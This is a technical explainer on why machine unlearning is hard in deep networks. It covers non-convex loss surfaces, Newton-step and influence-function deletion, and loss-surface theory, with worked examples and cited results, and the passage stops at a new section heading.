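# Why unlearning is hard in deep networks: non-convex loss surfaces, model size, training randomness and path dependence

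## What unlearning asks for, and the four obstacles

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, credit the term to Cao and Yang (2015) and note that most early work responded to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a "right to be forgotten", which they may invoke after a company has trained a model on their data. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, begin with the example of UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people. It notifies researchers when a participant withdraws, but they have already trained thousands of classifiers on its records.

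Erasing a record's effect from a deep neural network is hard, even though erasing the record itself from a database is simple. Researchers usually give four reasons, all of which concern how the network gets its weights: its loss surface is not convex, it is large, its training is random, and each training step builds on the ones before it.

### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of small units called neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and applies a fixed non-linear function to the result. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples, and training is a search for weights that make the loss small. The search uses the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss for each weight, or how fast the loss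 rises as that weight increases. Moving all the weights slightly against their slopes lowers the loss.

Working out the gradient over the whole training set for every move would take too long. The training program instead draws a mini-batch, a small group of examples (32, say), and makes one update from it:

w(t+1) = w(t) − (learning rate) × (gradient on batch t)

w(t) stands for all the weights after t updates. The learning rate is a small constant that sets the length of the step, and the gradient is an average over the examples in batch t, taken at the weights w(t). An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. A set of 50,000 images in batches of 256 gives 196 updates per epoch. In *Deep Unlearn*, a comparison of 18 unlearning methods, Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024) chose to train for 182 epochs on the image collection CIFAR-10. At 196 updates per epoch, that comes to more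 than 35,000 updates, and each image is used directly in 182 of them.

The initial weights are random, and so is the order in which examples fall into batches. The program generates both from a number called the training seed, so a second run with the same seed uses the same weights and order. The results can still differ because, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning*, training often runs on parallel threads that finish in no fixed order. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Many training algorithms also keep running averages of past gradients and a count of the steps so far. Resuming such a run exactly requires these values, called the optimizer state, as well as the checkpoint.

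### What counts as having unlearned

The examples to delete form the forget set, and the rest of the training data form the retain set. The usual standard of comparison is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

Because of chance, training on all the data and then unlearning the forget set can produce many different models, some more probable than others. Training on the retain set alone also produces a distribution of models. Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning as having taken place when the two distributions are identical. If A is the training algorithm, U the unlearning step, D the full data and F the forget set, then U(A(D), D, F) must have the same distribution as A(D without F). Earlier that year, Ginart and colleagues had stated nearly the same condition for deleting a single example.

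Unlearning is judged by comparing distributions of models, even though a company usually has just one model to repair, because comparing two single models can't show whether unlearning worked. Two networks trained on the same data with different seeds end with different weights, so a gap between an unlearned model and one particular retrained model doesn't prove that unlearning failed. Equal weights don't prove that it succeeded either. For example, if a model's only weight is the average of its training data, that weight is 4 whether the model is trained on 2, 4 and 6 or on just 2 and 6, so nobody could tell from the weight whether the example 4 had been included.

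Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, extended this second point to real networks. They searched for mini-batches that excluded the forget set but gave almost the same gradients as the original ones. An owner can write these replacements into the training log, so that the old weights seem to come from the retain set alone, and claim to have unlearned without changing the model. The researchers concluded that unlearning is a property of the algorithm and that the final weights cannot establish it. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that such substitutions often leave errors several orders of magnitude larger than the differences from rerunning an honest log, so an auditor could notice them. The point about definitions still holds, because the averaging example needs no forgery.

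The definition also doesn't require the model to fail on the forget set. On CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, the original network of Cadet and colleagues classified 98% of the forget set correctly. The retrained network, which was not trained on those images, still got 55% of them right, the same share as on test images. The target for an unlearning method was therefore 55%, not zero. They also ran a statistical test that tries to tell forget images from test images by their loss. Even on retrained networks, it picked out 10% of the forget images under all ten seeds, so a positive result means little unless we know how often it occurs after retraining.

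Triantafillou and colleagues would call this goal "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including examples that nobody listed. The four obstacles apply to the narrower task of removing listed examples. Exact unlearning meets the definition fully, approximate unlearning aims only to come close, and certified unlearning has a proven bound on the remaining difference. Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on loose uses of the term in work on language models. Some researchers compare predictions instead of weights, a goal that *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls retrain equivalence.

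### Two published lists

The usual list of four obstacles comes from a short passage in a paper by Cadet and colleagues. Five years earlier, Bourtoule and colleagues gave four reasons why unlearning is hard, which only partly overlap with this list.

| Cadet and colleagues (2024) | Bourtoule and colleagues (2019) |
|---|---|
| The loss is not convex | Learning can end at any of many models that fit the data |
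| The models are large, so computation is costly | No separate entry |
| Initial weights and mini-batches are random | Batches, their order and parallel threads are random |
| Every update affects all later versions of the model | Training is incremental |
| No separate entry | Little is known about how each example affects the model |

The 2019 reasons include model size, though not under its own heading. Bourtoule and colleagues note that the known tools for measuring an example's influence need second derivatives of the loss, whose number grows with the square of the number of weights. A network with a million weights has a trillion of them. They also give the expense of retraining as the only motive for their work.

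The entry on influence is a real difference, though it looks more like a consequence of the other obstacles than a fifth one. In linear least-squares regression, where the loss is convex and the model small, the effect of an example can be calculated. Ginart and colleagues cite methods that delete one from a model with d weights in a number of operations proportional to d². An example's influence becomes unclear when the loss surface is complicated, the model is large and thousands of later updates have built on the example.

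Cadet and colleagues describe the dependence between updates by saying that the weights at epoch n+1 depend on the weights at update n. This mixes epochs with updates, but going by the update rule, they evidently mean that w(t+1) depends on w(t). A model with one weight illustrates the consequences. Let the loss on an example x be (w − x)²/2, so that the gradient is w − x. The weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the model trains on the example 8 and then on the example 4. The update on 8 moves the weight to 4, and the update on 4 leaves it there because the gradient is now zero. Without the 8 in the data, the update on 4 would have moved the weight from 0 to 2. Undoing only the step on 8 would return the weight to 0 instead of 2, because the 8 also changed the size of the next step. The order of the examples matters too, since training on 4 first and then on 8 gives a final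 weight of 5.

Path dependence can occur even on a simple convex loss like this one. Because the loss is convex, both orders still lead to 6, the average of the two examples, given enough further passes and ever smaller steps. On a non-convex surface, an early difference can lead training to a different minimum.

Randomness is an unusual item in both lists because the definition of unlearning already allows for it. It is an obstacle mainly when checking the result, since one model is a single sample and estimating a distribution takes many. Cadet and colleagues had to generate 640 models for their strongest test. Randomness therefore adds to the computation that model size already requires.

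Later surveys rearrange the same material. *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) keeps randomness and incremental training and adds "catastrophic unlearning", a sharp loss of accuracy after deletion. This is a type of failure rather than a cause of it.

### Convex in the outputs, not in the weights

Cadet and colleagues cite only one paper for non-convexity, *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (reference 32), which Choromanska, Henaff, Mathieu, Ben Arous and LeCun posted in January 2015. It studies training, and what its findings mean for deletion is a separate question.

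A function is convex if its graph, like a bowl, never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, and if the bowl has no flat floor, there is exactly one. Training that reaches the minimum then ends at the same weights whatever the seed, and deletion has a definite target, the weights that minimize the loss on the retain set. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) reports that efficient unlearning algorithms with proved guarantees exist for convex models, but that such guarantees are often lacking for deep networks.

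In the 2019 paper, Bourtoule and colleagues write that stochastic gradient descent, the mini-batch procedure above, can converge to "one of the many local minima for any convex loss function". The wording is a slip, since the local minima of a convex function are all equally low and form one connected region, so they would pose no difficulty. They probably had in mind that the usual loss functions are convex in the network's outputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) note in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that even when the cost is convex as a function of the network's outputs, it is in general highly non-convex as a function of the parameters.

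The smallest example has two weights in a row, a and b, so that an input of 1 produces the output ab. *Piecewise convexity of artificial neural networks* (2016) uses the same product to show how convexity fails. Suppose the correct output is 1 and the loss is (output − 1)². This loss is a parabola in the output, and so convex, but it is not convex in the weights. It is 0 at a = b = 1 and at a = b = −1, but 1 at the midpoint, a = b = 0, so the surface rises above the line that joins the two minima. If b stays fixed, the loss is convex in a alone. Convexity fails because the network multiplies one weight by another, as every network with more than one layer does.

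Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), the number of equivalent minima that arise this way grows factorially with the width of the layer, and ten neurons already allow 3,628,800 arrangements. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) counts the abundance of global minima as a benefit, because training needs to find only one. It is a drawback for unlearning, because there is no single set of weights to aim at and two retrained models may make the same predictions with very different weights.

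### What retraining avoids

Retraining from scratch avoids most of these obstacles. It requires no more knowledge of the loss surface than the first training run did. Its randomness is harmless because a retrained model is, by construction, a sample from the distribution that the definition specifies. No update in the new run depends on the forget set, so there is no chain of effects to trace. But it takes a full training run for every deletion, or for every group of deletions that the owner can process together. Ginart and colleagues concluded in 2019 that every learning algorithm supports deletion by retraining, so the challenge is computational. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2023) add in *Machine Unlearning* that the owner must still have access to the original data.

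Non-convexity, randomness and the dependence between updates therefore obstruct methods that start from the existing weights and try to do less work than a new run. The top-ranked method in the comparison by Cadet and colleagues ran on average 5.3 times as fast as retraining, but without any proof that it had removed what it was meant to remove. If the amount of computation is the only obstacle to retraining, a method that repeats the relevant part of the original training without the forget set should avoid the other three obstacles but require extra computation or storage, while a method that edits the finished weights should run into at least one of those three.

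## Deleting an example with one Newton step: exact in a simple convex model, unreliable in a deep network

The most direct way to edit a trained model's weights is to estimate where the minimum of the loss would be without the forget set and move the weights there in one step. Newton's method, a standard tool for minimizing functions, provides this estimate. In some convex models the step ends exactly where retraining would, but in deep networks it can end far away, and in the worst cases it makes the model useless.

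### The step and a convex example

The Hessian is the square matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and it describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. In a model with one weight, the Hessian is a single number, the ordinary second derivative. For most deep networks, it is too large to store.

A slope g that changes at a constant rate H reaches zero after a move of −g/H. The Newton step applies this rule to all the weights together:

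new weights = old weights − (inverse Hessian) × (gradient)

For unlearning, the Hessian and gradient are those of the retained loss, the sum of the losses on the retain set. Newton's method approximates this loss with a quadratic surface that has the same slope and curvature at the current weights. If that surface is bowl-shaped, the step moves the weights to its lowest point.

In the earlier model with one weight and the loss (w − x)²/2, training on 1, 2 and 9 gives their average, 4. After the 9 is removed, the gradient at w = 4 is (4 − 1) + (4 − 2) = 5. The Hessian is 2, because each remaining number contributes 1. The Newton step therefore moves w to 4 − 5/2 = 1.5, the average of 1 and 2, which is also what retraining gives. The step is exact because the loss is quadratic, and it would reach 1.5 even from w = 100.

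At the minimum of the full loss, the full gradient is zero, so the retained gradient is the negative of the deleted example's gradient. Here the 9 has the gradient 4 − 9 = −5. Statisticians have used a close relative of the Newton step, the influence function, since the 1970s. It measures how the minimum shifts when one example counts slightly less, and extrapolates to full removal. The usual formula uses the Hessian of the whole data set, which is 3 here, and gives 4 − 5/3, or about 2.33. With thousands of examples, the full and retained Hessians are almost equal, and much of the literature treats the two methods as the same.

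### A certificate for linear models

In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) used the Newton step in an unlearning method that comes with a proof. The method applies to linear models, which multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results. Training minimizes a convex loss plus an L2 regularization penalty equal to λn/2 times the squared length of the weight vector, where n is the number of examples and λ is a constant. With this penalty, the total loss curves upwards in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum and its Hessian always has an inverse.

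In least-squares regression the Hessian is the same at all weights, so one step deletes an example exactly. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class, the curvature depends on the weights and the step lands slightly off target. Guo and colleagues measure the miss by the length of the retained gradient at the new weights, which would be zero at the true minimum. They prove that this residual is at most

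4γC² / (λ²(n − 1))

C is an upper limit on the length of any single example's gradient, γ limits how fast the second derivative of the loss can change, and no input vector may be longer than 1. For logistic regression, C is 1 and γ is 1/4, so the error bound becomes 1/(λ²(n − 1)), which shrinks with more data or a stronger penalty.

Even a small residual can reveal that the deleted example was in the training data. Suppose only one training example uses a certain feature. A model trained from zero weights without that example keeps the feature's weight at exactly zero, so even a tiny non-zero weight after unlearning reveals that the example was used. Guo and colleagues hide the residual by adding a random linear term to the loss at training time. They can then guarantee that, for any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set differs from the probability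 under retraining by a factor of at most e^ε. A looser version also allows a small probability δ of failure.

The amount of noise sets a limit on the total residual. After each deletion, the program adds a bound on the new residual to a running total, and it retrains from scratch when the total exceeds the limit. Unusual examples, such as oddly shaped digits, add more to the total than typical ones. In a test on telling handwritten 3s from 8s, a deletion took 0.04 seconds and training took 15.6 seconds. In a test on photographs of scenes, the linear model, which used features from a fixed network, could support more than 10,000 deletions before retraining, but its accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%.

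The proof assumes a unique minimum, training that reaches or nearly reaches it, and curvature that changes slowly. In a deep network, the method covers only a linear last layer, and the layers below must be trained on public data or with enough noise to hide each example. Guo and colleagues list non-convex losses as "unsupported" and suggest that a proof for them might have to show that deletion does not push the model out of its local optimum.

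### Many deletions in a row

Each approximate deletion starts from the result of the previous one. In the method of Guo and colleagues, the worst-case residual grows in proportion to the number of examples deleted one at a time. If the owner deletes m examples together, using one Hessian for all of them, the worst-case residual grows with m². Errors add up in one-by-one deletion because each step uses only the gradient of the example being deleted, as though the previous step had ended exactly at the minimum, so it doesn't correct the error left by earlier steps.

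A Newton step that uses the gradient over all the retained data can correct errors left by earlier deletions, because that gradient reflects them. Shang, Zou and colleagues analysed such steps in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026), assuming that the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples. In their setting, the owner may delete a fixed fraction of the data, one example at a time, and adds random noise to every model before publishing it. The number of Newton steps needed per deletion depends on two conditions.

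| What the owner may keep between deletions | Guarantee for each published model separately | Guarantee for the whole published sequence |
|---|---|---|
| The weights before noise | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Only the published, noisy weights | 2 steps | 3 steps |

These numbers hold with high probability for large data sets, and Shang and colleagues prove that they cannot be lowered in the worst case. In one of their experiments, they made 300 deletions from a logistic regression with 1,200 examples and 300 weights, and the owner kept only noisy weights. Before the last deletion, the model's distance from the retrained one averaged about 3,350 times the error permitted by the guarantee for the whole sequence, mostly because of the noise. The first Newton step cut this to 139 times the permitted error, and the final model was at 0.03 times. In another experiment, gradient descent needed at least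 125 times as many arithmetic operations as the Newton steps for the same job. In that experiment, 14 of 3,000 deletions needed further optimization after the third Newton step.

So errors need not build up over a long series of deletions, at least in regularized convex models. The analysis also assumes Gaussian features and a deletion order that does not depend on the published models. Shang and colleagues leave non-convex models to future work, and their result doesn't carry over to deep networks. Other recent theory has a similar restriction. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, for example, relies on uniformly convex regularizers.

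### A loss with two valleys

A model with a single weight can show what goes wrong without convexity. Let the retained loss be (w² − 1)² + 0.2w, which has one valley near w = 1 and a deeper one near w = −1, and let the example to be deleted add −0.6w. The full loss is then (w² − 1)² − 0.4w. This loss slopes down to the right at w = 0, so gradient descent with small steps from there ends near w = 1.05.

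Without the example, the loss at w = 0 slopes down to the left, and retraining from there ends near −1.02. The Newton step starts at 1.05, where the retained loss has a gradient of 0.6 and a Hessian of about 9.15, so it moves the weight by 0.07, to about 0.98. A second step reaches 0.974, the bottom of the right-hand valley, and further steps stay there. The retained loss at this minimum is about 0.20, compared with −0.20 at the retrained weight. The first step gets close to the bottom of the valley, but training entered that valley only because of the deleted example.

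Suppose training on the same surface stopped early, at w = 0.58, on its way to the right. The curve is almost straight there, with a Hessian of about 0.04. Because the Newton step divides by this value, it would send the weight to about 37. If training had stopped at 0.3, the Hessian would be −2.92. The step would move the weight left to about −0.01, close to the top of the hill between the valleys, and the loss would rise from 0.89 to 1.00.

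In a model with many weights, the eigenvalues of the Hessian replace this single number. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of a set of perpendicular directions, and the step along that direction is the slope divided by the eigenvalue. An eigenvalue close to zero produces a huge step, a negative one moves the weights towards a maximum of the loss along that direction, and one that is exactly zero means the Hessian has no inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that training of modern networks usually stops at weights that are not a minimum, where the Hessian is singular or has eigenvalues of both signs.

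Practitioners have two standard ways to repair the Hessian. One is damping, which adds a small positive constant to every eigenvalue. The other is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, the Hessian that the loss would have if the network's outputs were linear in the weights. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues because common losses are convex in the outputs. Both methods make the Newton step computable, but the step still doesn't move the weights from one valley of the loss surface to another.

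### What influence functions compute in a network

Koh and Liang brought influence functions to machine learning in 2017 and reported good results on a network with 2,600 weights. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how widely such results hold. For each network, they estimated how deleting various training examples would change the loss on a test example. They compared each estimate with the actual change after further training from the finished weights without the deleted example. Their main measure of agreement was the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank the examples in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

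They first tested a tiny network on Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. With weight decay, the penalty on large weights that Guo and colleagues also use, the correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular and the correlation fell to 0.51, even with damping. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Because the Hessian was exact, a crude approximation of its inverse did not cause these low correlations.

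On the handwritten digits of MNIST, with weight decay and the test image that had the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for the network with 2,600 weights, 0.51 for one with 44,000 and 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, however, the 18-layer ResNet-18 had a higher correlation without weight decay (0.69) than with it (0.42). On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, correlations stayed below 0.15 for both of the test images tried. The ImageNet comparison was itself unreliable. Training for two more epochs on all the data, with nothing deleted, lowered the loss on one of those test images by 0.68, a change large enough that it could easily hide the effect of deleting one training image.

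Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

- **Warm start.** The formula describes what happens if training continues from the finished weights, whereas retraining starts afresh.
- **Proximity.** Damping holds the new weights close to the old ones.
- **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, further training changes the model even when nothing is deleted.
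- **Linearization.** The formula extrapolates along a straight line.
- **Solver.** Programs only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient.

In the two-valley example, the warm-start gap is the distance from 0.974 to −1.02, and the linearization error is the distance from 0.981 to 0.974. The first three of the five parts were also the largest in the networks that Bae and colleagues tested. All five were small in logistic regression.

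They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights that result from raising the loss on the deleted example while keeping the weights and the predictions on the training data close to those of the existing model. For each network, they deleted 20 training examples, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with three ways of computing the effect on test loss. The table gives the Pearson correlations on MNIST, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line.

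| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Further training from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With so few deletions, the individual figures are uncertain, but the gap between the last column and the others is too wide to be chance. Bae and colleagues recommend the PBRF for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It is a poor target for unlearning because it is designed to preserve the existing model's predictions, including whatever the deleted example contributed to them.

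*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied the idea to language models, adopting the PBRF view and the damped Gauss–Newton matrix. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their settings. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, doubts about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the loose connection between changes in a model's weights and changes in its behaviour.

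### Repairing the step

Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed recent test of Newton steps as an unlearning method in *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*. They trained a network with 20,728 weights to recognize ten kinds of clothing. The network was small enough for a computer to store the whole Hessian. Many of the Hessian's eigenvalues were zero or close to it, and in the language model Llama-2 they also found negative ones. They then deleted one class of clothing from the small network's training data. A network retrained without that class classified 81.3% of the test images correctly. Accuracy was 9.3% after a Newton step with damping of 0.001, and 8.4% after one with a pseudo-inverse, which skips the directions of exactly zero curvature. Guessing would give 10%. The average lengths of the two updates were 839 and 3,709, respectively.

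Their remedy, cubic regularization, adds a penalty proportional to the cube of the step's length, which in effect chooses the damping automatically. The updates shrank to a length of about 0.4. A version that uses small random batches reached 81.0% accuracy on test images and 0.1% on the deleted class, where the retrained network scored 0%. It took 36 seconds, compared with 61 for retraining. The version that uses the full Hessian took 6,355 seconds, about a hundred times as long as retraining.

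Bui and colleagues say that their methods converge to the same loss as retraining, but their theorems guarantee only a point where the retained gradient is almost zero and no direction curves strongly downwards. In the two-valley example, 0.974 and −1.02 are both such points, and their losses differ. The Llama-2 results also give reason for caution. After five rounds of deletion from the model's fine-tuning data, a test that tries to recognize deleted training text scored 99.9 on a scale where 50 is guessing, compared with 100 on the original model and 87.8 on the retrained one. Bui and colleagues attribute the high score to differences between the forget and test texts, but those differences were also present for the retrained model, so they can't explain why the unlearned model scored 12 points higher.

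Damping can keep a Newton step from exploding and wrecking a deep network. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) used the Gauss–Newton matrix and scaled each step to change the model's outputs by a roughly constant amount. Their main aim was to suppress unwanted outputs, but they also tried the method on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model learns facts about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. After a single step, the model resembled the retrained model more closely and stayed more useful than with earlier methods. They offer no guarantee for neural networks, because they do not know how much error comes from treating the network as linear and training as complete. Even when the benchmark scores are good, it is still unknown whether the weights end up where retraining would have put them.

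### Following the whole training run

The Hessian describes the loss surface at the end of training, not how the weights got there. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) instead computed an example's influence through the entire training run. They fixed the seed, so the final model depended only on the data, and worked backwards through every update to find how the final loss would change if the example counted slightly less. When they trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with random 1% subsets removed, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, against 0.25 for the best earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model, it was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than chance. Much of the earlier methods' failure therefore came from using only the end of training to estimate the effect of the whole run.

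MAGIC predicts a model's losses after deletion but does not produce the unlearned weights. It also works only if training is smooth, meaning that small changes in how much an example counts have steady effects. In the two-valley example it would still predict 0.98, because it uses the derivative with the example fully counted, and the model's weight switches valleys only once the example counts for less than a third of its original amount.

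The method can also fail over long training runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied it to a language model with 86 million weights, trained from scratch for 30,518 steps. Values in the backward calculation grew by at least 0.4% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵², and 45% of the scores overflowed. Clipping the values prevented the overflow, but the predictions then agreed with retraining hardly better than chance, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99.

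Even accurate scores applied only to the training run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks of text barely correlated with the old ones (−0.01 to 0.09). *f-INE* (2025) reports that older influence scores also become inconsistent when only the order of the data changes.

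## The 2015 study of loss surfaces, and what later studies mean for unlearning

At best, a Newton step takes a network to the bottom of the valley it is already in. Whether that is good enough depends on how many other valleys the loss surface has and how much they differ. Cadet and colleagues cite *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* for non-convexity. In that paper, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) set out to explain why repeated training runs of a large network give very similar results even though the loss has many local minima. Researchers who trained small networks in the late 1980s and early 1990s had found the results unreliable.

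### A network as a sum over paths

The 2015 analysis covers a fully connected network that sorts inputs into two classes using a single output. Its neurons use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive, and passes that sum on unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

This makes it possible to write the output as a sum over paths. A path starts at one input, goes through one neuron in each layer and ends at the output. If every neuron on it is on, the path contributes the input multiplied by all the weights along the way. If any of them is off, it contributes nothing. Suppose the input is 2 and there are two hidden neurons. The first has a weight of 3 going in and 0.5 going out, so it receives 6 and its path contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. The second has weights of −1 and 4. It receives −2 and is off, so the output is 3. The general formula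 is

output = q × (sum over all paths of X · A · w₁w₂…w_H)

X is the input at the start of the path, A is 1 if the path is active and 0 if not, H is the number of layers of weights, and q is a scaling constant. Paths far outnumber weights; for example, a network with 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons has 7,550 weights and 250,000 paths.

Choromanska and colleagues then simplified this sum until it matched a formula that physicists had already studied. They assumed that the inputs are drawn independently for every path from a normal distribution, although in a real network one input feeds many paths. They also assumed that each path is active with the same probability, whatever the input. The redundancy assumption is that a network with far fewer distinct weights would make almost the same predictions. They cited evidence that up to 95% of the weights in some large networks are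 redundant. The uniformity assumption is that these distinct weights are spread evenly over the connections, so that every product of H weights occurs about equally often. Finally, they fixed the sum of the squared weights, which places the weights on a sphere.

With a further simplification that makes the loss linear in the output, and apart from constants, the loss becomes

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) × (sum of X(i₁,…,i_H) · w(i₁)⋯w(i_H))

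Here Λ is the number of distinct weights. The sum runs over all ordered choices of H weights, and each choice has its own random coefficient X. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet whose atoms point in irregular directions, with the weights in place of the atoms' spins.

### A narrow band of low minima

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had worked out in 2010 where the critical points of this energy lie. A critical point, where the gradient is zero, can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, from which the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. The index of a critical point is the number of negative eigenvalues of the Hessian, which counts the independent directions in which the surface curves downward, so a local minimum has index 0.

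When Λ is large, almost all critical points with a low index lie in a narrow band between the global minimum, −ΛE₀, and −ΛE∞, where E∞ = 2√((H−1)/H). For three layers of weights, the formulas give a band from about −1.657Λ to −1.633Λ, so its highest minima are within 1.5% of the lowest possible energy. The lowest part of the band contains only local minima. Saddle points of index 1 appear a little higher up, then those of index 2, and so on. The number of minima in the band grows exponentially with Λ. A critical point above the band is almost certainly a saddle point with many directions leading down, so gradient descent can leave it.

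Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that stochastic gradient descent ends up in this band and that the minima there are all of high quality. They advised against searching for the global minimum, which often overfits the training data. Reaching it from elsewhere in the band would also take exponentially long, because training would have to climb over a rise in the loss that grows with Λ.

The 2015 study tested the idea on real networks, using MNIST digits shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. The experiment used 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, all with one hidden layer. Each network started from different random weights and trained for 200 epochs. Some of the smallest networks ended with a poor test loss. Among larger networks, the test losses were closer together, even after rescaling to make the averages comparable. The correlation between training loss and test loss also fell as network size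 increased.

| Neurons in the hidden layer | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of training and test loss | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

If the training losses hardly differ, we would expect some of this fall, because a correlation weakens when one of the two quantities has a narrow range. The fall still supports the practical advice, since a slightly lower training loss is a weak predictor of how well a large network will do on new images.

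### What later theory kept

Choromanska and colleagues called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic". Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, tested the assumption about active paths, which they considered the least plausible. It implies that every neuron is on for roughly the same share of the inputs, but in ReLU networks trained to at least 97% accuracy on MNIST, that share differed widely between neurons. The share of neurons that were on for a given digit varied much less.

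They list two more difficulties with the spin-glass model. The Hessians of real networks have a few very large eigenvalues and many near zero, whereas the model implies that the eigenvalues follow a smooth, semicircular distribution. Even if the model described the average surface correctly, those average properties might never affect a training run of realistic length.

Baskerville and colleagues replaced ReLU with a general activation function, the fixed non-linear function that each neuron applies, and derived almost the same structure, including the band. The 2015 result therefore does not depend on ReLU. They also saw this insensitivity as a weakness of the model, because the choice of activation function can make a large difference to training in practice.

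A more basic limitation for unlearning is that the spin-glass model has random coefficients in place of a training set, so it contains no examples to delete. It therefore cannot predict how a deletion would shift a minimum or make it disappear. The experiment's simpler finding, that large networks trained from different starting points reach different weights with similar losses, still applies to unlearning.

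The original weights already have a low loss on the retain set, so a low loss there does not distinguish a retrained model from the original. Two networks with equal test losses can also make mistakes on different images, or differ in how much they reveal about the forget set.

Having many minima does not make unlearning impossible. The definition requires the right distribution of models, and the randomness of the original training run already supplies much of the spread needed. If the deleted example did not affect which minimum training reached, a small correction near the current weights could be enough. Unlearning is difficult when the example did affect which minimum was reached, as in the two-valley case.

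### Paths between minima

The two-valley example has only one weight, so the only way from one valley to the other is over the hill. With more weights, there may be a path around it. A loss barrier is the rise in loss along a path between two sets of weights, compared with the losses at its ends. Two minima, or modes, are mode connected if some path between them has almost no barrier. They are linearly mode connected if the straight line between them has almost no barrier. The points on that line are (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights at the two minima and t runs from 0 to 1.

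The earlier network, with output ab and loss (ab − 1)², has minima at a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. Every path between them passes through a point where a or b is zero and the loss is 1. Adding a second neuron changes the output to ab + cd, and the same two minima remain if c = d = 0. The straight line between them still reaches a loss of 1 at its midpoint, where all four weights are zero. But a curved path can keep the loss at zero by raising c and d as a and b fall to zero. If a = b = cos s and c = d = sin s, the output is cos² s + sin² s = 1 for every s, and increasing s from 0 to π takes the weights from one minimum to the other.

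Something similar happens in real networks. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues found that simple curves of low loss join the minima of separately trained networks, according to *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022). Researchers find such a curve by training a set of weights for its middle until the loss is low along the whole curve. These curves fit poorly with the spin-glass picture, in which the rise in loss between minima grows with the size of the network. With enough spare weights, the minima seem to belong to one connected region of low loss.

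Straight lines between separately trained networks usually cross barriers of higher loss. Part of the reason may be the order of the neurons, which can differ without affecting the predictions. Entezari and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the barriers would disappear once the neurons of one network were rearranged to match the other's, and later experiments gave this a good deal of support.

A low-loss path from the original weights to those of a retrained model may therefore exist. But if the retain-set loss is the same all along the path, an unlearning method can't use that loss to determine which way to go or where to stop.

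### Connecting one unlearned model to another

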